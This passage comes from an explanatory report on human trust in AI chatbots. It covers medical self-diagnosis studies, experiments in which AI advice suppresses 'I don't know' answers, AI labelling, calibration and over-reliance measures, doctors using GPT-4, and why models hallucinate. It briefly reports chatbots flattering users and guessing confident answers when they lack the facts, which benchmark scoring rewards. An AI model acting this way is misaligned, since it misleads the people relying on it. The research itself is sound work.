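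The later loss came when users chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Users would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two users explained their choices as if the chatbot were a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

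The scoring probably exaggerates this loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a user who copied down everything the chatbot had mentioned would have scored about 69%. Participants were paid £2.25 each and did not have the symptoms themselves, so some may have written down one condition and moved on. The question about what to do next avoids this problem because it allowed only one answer, and the gap between models and users on it was much smaller.

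Some failures were the chatbots'. They sometimes gave too much weight to an unimportant detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and in two of the 30 conversations they added wrong suggestions to correct ones after the user gave more information. One chatbot recommended both an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed such mistakes and redirected the conversation, even though they had no medical training.

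The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did in a scenario did not predict how well real people did in it. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss difficulties that real patients have.

### Whether newer chatbots do better

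The models tested were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. OpenAI said in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that it had retired its model used in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. Models have clearly improved on exams. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that four models scored 92% to 99% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions.

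However, greater medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the 2024 models already did this in 94.9% of cases when they had the facts. They had more room to improve at advising people where to seek care. Newer chatbots could also question users better and present their conclusions more clearly, but exam scores don't measure these abilities.

Evidence on how newer models perform with real users is limited. KIOS describes a separate test by researchers including Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. The test also had no lay users, so it measured the chatbots' judgement, not the effects of users' ignorance. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a general practitioner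 who worked on the Oxford study writes that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but does not name the studies.

Repeating the experiment would provide the most useful evidence, and the Oxford team plans to do so in other countries and languages, and over time. Researchers in China have registered a trial, described in Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, that compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI evaluation network at Stanford, objected to the original experiment because people asking about made-up symptoms may behave differently from people asking about their own. The same objection may apply to both new projects. A real patient can answer a follow-up question that the scenario did not cover, but may also be frightened or in pain.

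### Losing the words "I don't know"

The people in the medical study knew they needed help. Ignorance does more damage when people do not notice it, and a chatbot may make it harder to notice by giving them an answer when they would otherwise have had none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 participants. Quattrociocchi and Capraro had earlier helped propose the idea of Epistemia.

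Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and they used a model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered the questions incorrectly. If the model had been reliable, following its advice would have been sensible, and the researchers could not have told whether participants were delegating sensibly or failing to notice their own ignorance.

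In Study 1a, participants put their questions to the live model. The later experiments reused its answers from Study 1a, three for each question. Participants in Studies 1a to 3 chose whether to see the AI's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. In the paid conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
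|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses in every experiment. It also lowered the number of right answers, so some people must have given up a right answer they knew or could have guessed. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

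Unpaid participants seem to have done little more than copy the AI's answers. Of the 18 prepared answers, one said that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, which the researchers' marking scheme accepted. Another described white football shirts with blue trim, where the scheme accepted "white". Somebody who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11% on average, and the unpaid groups with access to the AI scored between 7% and 11%.

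Paid participants got more answers right and, when they had the choice, consulted the AI less often, but they still answered far too many questions. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, paid participants with the AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, which works out at a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this.

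How far this finding applies to ordinary use depends on what the participants could have known. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the collapse cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and they may have expected the AI to be about as good as the chatbots they use at home. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, the models were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone who trusts a usually reliable kind of source and happens to get a bad one has made a mistake, but not necessarily an unreasonable one. The researchers have not tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right.

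The confidence ratings cannot separate unnoticed ignorance from miscalibration, because they come from a single question about confidence in the answer. A participant who reports 76% confidence in "yellow" may no longer realise that they don't remember the uniform, which would be unnoticed ignorance. Or they may know that they don't remember it and trust the AI, which would be miscalibration. Asking people how likely they would have been to know the answer by themselves would help distinguish the two. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say whether trust, fewer perceived downsides to answering or the fluency of the text explains the effect.

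### Hiding the source

Hannigan and colleagues suggest making chatbots part of routine decisions. Because some people reject good output when it comes from a chatbot, they also suggest anonymising the information or "even personifying" it, so that it carries the same weight as what experts say.

Experiments confirm that people rate text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, varied only the stated author of medical advice. Readers rated advice labelled "human" as more reliable than advice labelled "AI" by 0.28 standard deviations, which is a small effect. A random reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Labelling the advice as the joint work of a human and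 an AI did not raise its ratings.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* reports a study in which psychologists and psychotherapists compared advice from an AI with advice from experts without being told which was which. They could not tell the two apart and on the whole preferred the AI's advice, yet 93.55% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. Some may have liked a piece of advice first and concluded from its quality that an expert had written it, so the figure does not necessarily show prejudice.

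Not everyone discounts advice from an AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when it seemed to come from a human radiologist. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people gave more credit to a nurse's advice than to an AI's, but that it mattered more whether the advice seemed intuitive. Hiding the source would not help patients who know too little about the subject and reject correct advice because it sounds odd.

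Labels also affect how people rate a text more than how much it influences them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that the label made a text about a policy seem less accurate but did not significantly change support for the policy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A plain notice that it was an AI made no detectable difference, and stronger warnings lowered trust a little but hardly changed how far its advice swayed people. If labels change decisions this little, removing them is unlikely to make people follow much more good advice.

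Removing AI labels could also do harm. A reader who knows a chatbot wrote a market report has a reason to look up its references, but one who thinks a colleague wrote it may assume they exist. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found signs of this attention. Participants noticed more differences between expert and AI advice when both carried an AI label than when both carried an expert label. According to the study, attributing AI advice to a person gives users the wrong basis for deciding how much to trust it.

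Personifying the chatbot therefore looks like the worst version of the remedy. It misinforms readers about the source, and people already personify chatbots without encouragement, as did the participant in the medical study who relied on how confident the AI "seemed". It could also help people who want to conceal their use of AI for other reasons. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors as less competent and less trustworthy if a description mentioned that they used AI, even for administration. A doctor might hide the chatbot's part in a diagnosis to protect their own reputation rather than the patient's decision.

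Temporary anonymity is easier to defend. To give good ideas a fair hearing, a committee could score proposals without knowing which ones a chatbot wrote, then learn the sources before deciding what to check and what to adopt. This would work only if the style did not reveal the author, but participants in the financial study could tell expert advice from AI advice even without a label.

Routinely consulting a chatbot can also lead to more wrong answers. In Study 4 by Marcoccia and colleagues, which is close to an extreme case of routine consultation, an AI answer appeared beside every question. When those answers were bad, unpaid participants got 7% right instead of 27%. An organisation that makes consultation routine should therefore know how well the chatbot answers the kinds of questions its staff will ask, and might ask staff to write down their own view before they see the chatbot's.

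### Helping people who do not know the subject

Teaching users how chatbots work may reduce their ignorance of the tool, but it will not teach them medicine or law. An expert could review the answer instead. In the X-ray study, by contrast, the AI advised the doctors, and the non-specialists among them gained the most from correct advice with markings on the image. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it does not show whether they would have caught a mistake.

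Experts do not always improve on a chatbot's answers. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians the transcripts of patients' conversations with a Google chatbot and asked them to list possible diagnoses. The chatbot's lists were significantly more accurate, but the clinicians could not examine or question the patients. This suggests letting expert reviewers talk to patients where the main risk is that patients leave out symptoms, because an expert who only reads the transcript may miss them too.

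A chatbot can also ask the user questions. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The others interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose. Among people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The standard questions and the model's own worked about equally well, so developers may not need to write a script for every field.

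People seem willing to tolerate the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of another Google prototype, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered at once. Many also wanted to know how to manage a condition, which the early prototypes handled less well.

The Fitbit result has two limits. Only 1,228 of the participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers did not record what the users concluded. They measured how often the chatbot's top five possible diagnoses included the right one, which was 77.7% of the time. A user who picked one of the five at random would be right less than 16% of the time, and the people in the Oxford study chose little better than at random from shorter lists. An interview can recover symptoms that a patient forgets to mention,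 but the patient still needs to know which possibility is the most urgent and what to do about it. A chatbot that states this plainly would rely less on the patient's medical knowledge than one that supplies a longer list.

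## Miscalibration: trusting a chatbot too much or too little

Miscalibrated trust in a chatbot can lead users to act on its errors if they trust it too much, or to discard correct answers or spend hours confirming them if they trust it too little.

### Calibration and discrimination

Users are calibrated if their confidence in a chatbot's answers matches how often the answers are right. Of the answers a user is 90% sure of, 90% should be right, and of those they are 60% sure of, 60%. If a user is 90% sure of 100 answers and only 70 are right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level.

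To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same user is 60% sure of another 100 answers and 55 are right, the second gap is 5 points and the calibration error is 12.5 points. Being 20 points too doubtful counts the same as being 20 points too sure.

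Miscalibration leads to bad decisions about checking. Suppose, as before, that a check costs $30 and finds 80% of errors. A user who believes that 10% of answers are wrong will check whenever an error would cost more than $375. If 30% are really wrong, checking is worthwhile above $125, so the user skips worthwhile checks when an error would cost between $125 and $375. If only 2% are wrong, checking is worthwhile only above $1,875, so the user wastes money on checks when an error would cost between $375 and $1,875.

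Like the client with the lease question, a calibrated user may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Suppose that 70 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right and a user is 70% sure of each one. This user is perfectly calibrated but has no more confidence in the right answers than in the wrong ones. With time to check 30 answers, they would have to choose at random and would find about nine of the 30 errors. Another user is 60% sure of every right answer and 50% sure of every wrong one. This user is badly calibrated, with an average error of 43 percentage points, but would find every error by checking the 30 answers they doubt most.

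The second user has perfect discrimination, which is the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a user has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The user who is 70% sure of everything scores 0.5.

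### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Calibration and discrimination describe what users believe. To describe what they do, researchers count how often users follow the chatbot when it is right and when it is wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| | User follows the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right (80 answers) | 72 | 8 |
| Chatbot is wrong (20 answers) | 15 | 5 |

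The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user follows, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

The rates are shares of different totals, so a higher rate of over-reliance doesn't necessarily make it the bigger problem. If the user finds the right answer in three of the five cases where they reject a wrong one, they end up with 75 right answers, compared with 80 if they had followed the chatbot every time.

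Using one's own judgement therefore beats following every answer only if the errors a user fixes outnumber the right answers they discard. Let p be the chance that the chatbot is wrong, as before, o the over-reliance rate, u the under-reliance rate, and r the chance that a user who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. The condition is

**p × (1 − o) × r > (1 − p) × u.**

This condition becomes harder to meet as chatbots improve. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who rejects 5% of its right answers loses 4.75 of them per 100 questions and can gain at most five by correcting the chatbot's errors.

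The over-reliance rate is also calculated with hindsight. A user might get half the questions right alone and be unable to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, this user does best by always following it. Their over-reliance rate is then 100%, even though they are making the best use of what they know. A high rate is therefore evidence that a user is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but whether they were wrong to follow the chatbot depends on how well they would have done without it.

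### What models know and what their readers think they know

The probabilities a language model computes when it picks an answer carry some information about whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of that information reaches the reader. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but it used models that are now old (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o).

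Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a chatbot's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some had multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and others had trivia questions. None of the participants could see the model's own probabilities.

In the first experiment, the models wrote their explanations in their normal style. The models' probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. Readers also overestimated how reliable the answers to the multiple-choice questions were. Their calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 29 points, and readers who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better.

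The size of the calibration error depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the models' levels of confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on these questions. The same reader might now be underconfident about chatbots that answer about 95% of multiple-choice news questions correctly. The discrimination result is more worrying, because a more reliable chatbot does not by itself help readers spot the remaining errors.

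The second experiment varied the certainty and length of the explanations. They opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. Readers sensibly trusted the unsure answers less. But they also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

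Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanation can sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may teach models to write them. Or a model that has already produced an answer may then write whatever text best fits it. Their experiments did not test either idea.

Readers of the multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer themselves. They agreed with the chatbot 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of the same questions. These readers overestimated the chatbot, but they would still have done slightly better by following it more often, because the questions were hard and they had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

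### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

In their three experiments, 1,372 participants tried to solve seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

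In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on every puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they under-relied on it about 7% of the time when it was right and over-relied on it about 80% of the time when it was wrong.

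People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Surrender looks harmful in the 31.5% result, which covers only the faulty answers. Shaw and Nave report that these made up approximately half of the chatbot's answers. With an even split, people with access solved (71.0 + 31.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 51% on average, about five points more than people working alone.

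The later experiments support this reading. In the second, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, some earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| Experiment and group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 80% | 46% | 51% |
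| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 47% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% | 50% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% | 63% |

In four of the five groups, people were more accurate on average with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time than without one. The differences are small, and in the last two experiments the figures without a chatbot come from one puzzle per person, so they have a margin of error of about six points either way. But there is no sign in these results that access to the chatbot made people worse at the puzzles overall.

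Average accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If people had behaved as they did in the first experiment at every error rate, access would have lowered their accuracy only when the chatbot was wrong more than about 64% of the time. The AI in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues had an error rate well above that, and accuracy fell. With a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time, the behaviour seen in the first experiment would have raised accuracy from 46% to about 69%.

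Participants did not reliably tell right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, someone who accepted all the right advice and solved the other puzzles as well as people working alone would have got about 73% right. Participants who said they trusted AI more did not come closer to this. Across the three experiments, the gap between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice was wider than other participants'. The gap was narrower among participants who did better on a short intelligence test or who enjoyed effortful thinking.

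Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. By that standard many of their participants behaved reasonably, since even a chatbot that was wrong half the time was right slightly more often than the average person working alone. Shaw and Nave still worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

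The experiments cannot show directly how much participants thought. Shaw and Nave counted a trial as surrender whenever a participant consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2% of the trials where it could have misled someone. But the wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach unaided. A participant who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered.

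Confidence ratings give better evidence of miscalibration. In the first experiment, people working alone rated their confidence at 65.3 out of 100 but solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so they were overconfident by about 20 points. People with the chatbot rated theirs at 77.0 and solved about 51%, a gap of about 26 points. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence on each puzzle separately, and the gap was almost the same without the chatbot (about 25 points) as with it (26). But they were about as confident when the chatbot had misled them as when it had helped.

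Hannigan and colleagues associate miscalibration with work that is hard to check. These results suggest that it also matters in easily checked work, since anyone can test an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two prices. However, the stakes were low, and Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

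### Doctors who scored lower than the chatbot

Doctors have much more knowledge of their own to check a chatbot's answer against, and they may trust it too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) first drew attention to this with a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. All had their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

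The trial report suggests that the doctors may have ignored good advice, prompted the chatbot clumsily or held on to their first impressions, but as Sánchez points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. A doctor who typed in half the symptoms and got a poor answer had no good advice to ignore. Part of the loss in the Oxford experiment with laypeople arose in the same way. The scoring may also have favoured the chatbot, since it gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and a chatbot writes such lists without getting tired.

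Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, removed some of these obstacles. They had 70 doctors paste the whole case into a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on where the two disagreed. Some doctors saw the chatbot's opinion first. The others wrote down their own answers beforehand, which served as the measure of unaided performance.

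| Trial | Doctors without chatbot | Doctors with chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, chatbot first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |

(Everett and colleagues give the chatbot's own score as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results.) Both groups did significantly better with the chatbot than doctors did without it, and the chatbot alone did not do significantly better than either group. Much of the gap in the earlier trial therefore seems to have come from how the doctors used the chatbot, and a fixed reluctance to take its advice cannot have been the main cause. But this compares separate trials, and the newer one changed several things at once.

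Some under-reliance may have remained. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than doctors who committed to their own answers before seeing it. After the second group read the chatbot's opinion, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Those 83 will include cases where the doctor ignored good advice and cases where there was nothing to improve.

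Doctors who answered first may also have scored lower because their views influenced the chatbot's analysis. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggest that it did not keep the two separate. A doctor who takes the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation will then become more confident without good reason.

Other trials also found that chatbots help doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in cases with no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. Sánchez concludes that AI has not been shown to improve open-ended diagnosis, but excluded preprints from the review and describes the 2024 trial of 50 doctors as the only randomised one.

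### Doctors who followed planted errors

Researchers can measure over-reliance on a chatbot only when it gives wrong answers, and good chatbots may give too few. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which researchers added errors deliberately. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

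Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, provided the errors did not affect how doctors handled the others. Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

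The trial shows that wrong advice does more harm than right advice, even to doctors with training. It had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether advice that was wrong half the time was worse than no advice. Unaided doctors in the two American-led trials scored 74% and 75%, about the same as the group with planted errors, but those doctors were in another country. The trial also had no group without training, so, as Sánchez notes, the result does not show that the course was useless.

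Over-reliance among specialists can vary greatly with how a chatbot presents its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. Some worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's output, including its natural mistakes, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

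When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list adopted its first entry in 63% of cases if the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. Those who saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning adopted the wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning diagnosed significantly better than radiologists working alone, by 12.2 points. Better advice may explain part of that gain, since 80% of the step-by-step diagnoses were right, compared with 65% of the first entries on the lists. The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189, so length cannot account for the difference in over-reliance.

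Some of the doctors who seemed to follow an AI assistant's wrong answer would have given that answer anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how many in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations and ran in the background in the rest, without showing the doctor anything.

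When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Seeing the suggestion can account for only 17 percentage points of these matches, so counting them all as over-reliance would overstate the problem, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

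Doctors followed machines' mistakes before they had chatbots. Sánchez describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, so some of this deference has little to do with machines.

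People can also take a system's failure to flag a problem as evidence that there is none. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same kinds of scans with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A table of the AI answers that people followed and rejected would omit these errors, because the AI had made no suggestion. Similarly, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to list the problems in a contract might read the unlisted clauses less carefully and miss a problem there.

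## What brings trust closer to reliability

As their main remedy for miscalibration, Hannigan and colleagues advise users to track how accurate and useful a chatbot's answers turn out to be, and to adjust their trust accordingly. The idea comes from forecasting, where people score their past predictions about elections or wars to learn how far to trust the next one. Tracking can show users that they trust a chatbot too little as well as too much.

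### Keeping a log

For each answer, a user can log the kind of question, their confidence in the answer and whether it was right. They should write down their confidence before checking, because once they know an answer was wrong, they can easily believe they had doubted it all along.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, turns the log into one number. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

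**Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²**

N is the number of answers, confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A user whose confidence is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one scores 0, while a user whose confidence is always 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose an analyst logs ten answers, five about figures in company accounts and five about the size of markets, and is 80% sure of each. All five answers about accounts are right, but only two of the five about markets are. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.22. The table shows what the analyst would have scored with other confidence levels.

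| | Confidence about accounts (5 of 5 right) | Confidence about markets (2 of 5 right) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 80% | 80% | 0.22 |
| One lower figure for everything | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| A separate figure for each kind | 95% | 40% | 0.12 |

Seven of the ten answers were right, so if the analyst had been 70% sure of each one, they would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but their score would hardly have improved. Most of the possible improvement comes from trusting the chatbot more about accounts and less about markets. A log is therefore much more useful if it records different kinds of question separately.

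Ten checked answers are too few to judge a chatbot's reliability. A chatbot that is right only 60% of the time will still get five out of five right in about 8% of cases. Even after 100 answers of one kind, 90 of them right, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points. Colleagues who ask similar questions can collect enough checked answers sooner by sharing a log. They also need to check a random sample of answers, because people who check only the doubtful ones will record a higher error rate than the chatbot's usual one and trust it too little.

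Hannigan and colleagues recommend tracking a chatbot's accuracy in authenticated work, but answers in this kind of work are difficult to check. An investor entering an unfamiliar industry may wait years to find out whether the chatbot's advice was sound. The investor could log whether checkable facts in the advice, such as a competitor's revenue, are correct, but a chatbot that gets revenues right may still be poor at judging where the industry is going.

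A log of a chatbot's failures also goes out of date. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, planned to test people on questions that earlier chatbots had failed on, but found that newer models could answer most of them. Somebody relying on a log of those failures would have trusted the newer models too little. Updates can make a model worse, too. Hannigan and colleagues cite research in which chatbots became less accurate at identifying prime numbers.

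The right answer can change too. Yazan and colleagues used a question about which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment and Guyana soon afterwards. A record of how a chatbot answered questions about American companies may also be a poor guide to its answers about Japanese ones. Users can limit these problems by logging the date and the model's name, and by asking the chatbot a sample of old questions again after each update.

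### Why chatbots guess

Even a good log shows only the average reliability of a kind of answer. Users could better judge a single answer if the chatbot indicated when it was unsure, or declined to answer, but often it does neither. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

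Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from other people's. They prove, for an idealised case, that if a model's probabilities are calibrated, the share of such facts it gets wrong will be at least about the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model would be expected to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. This holds even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text mentions them often.

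Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

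A later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all the questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Still, o4-mini scored slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly.

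### Making errors cost points

The alternative is to deduct points for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model whose answer has a chance c of being right can expect c − (1 − c) × L points from giving it. Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when

**c > L / (1 + L).**

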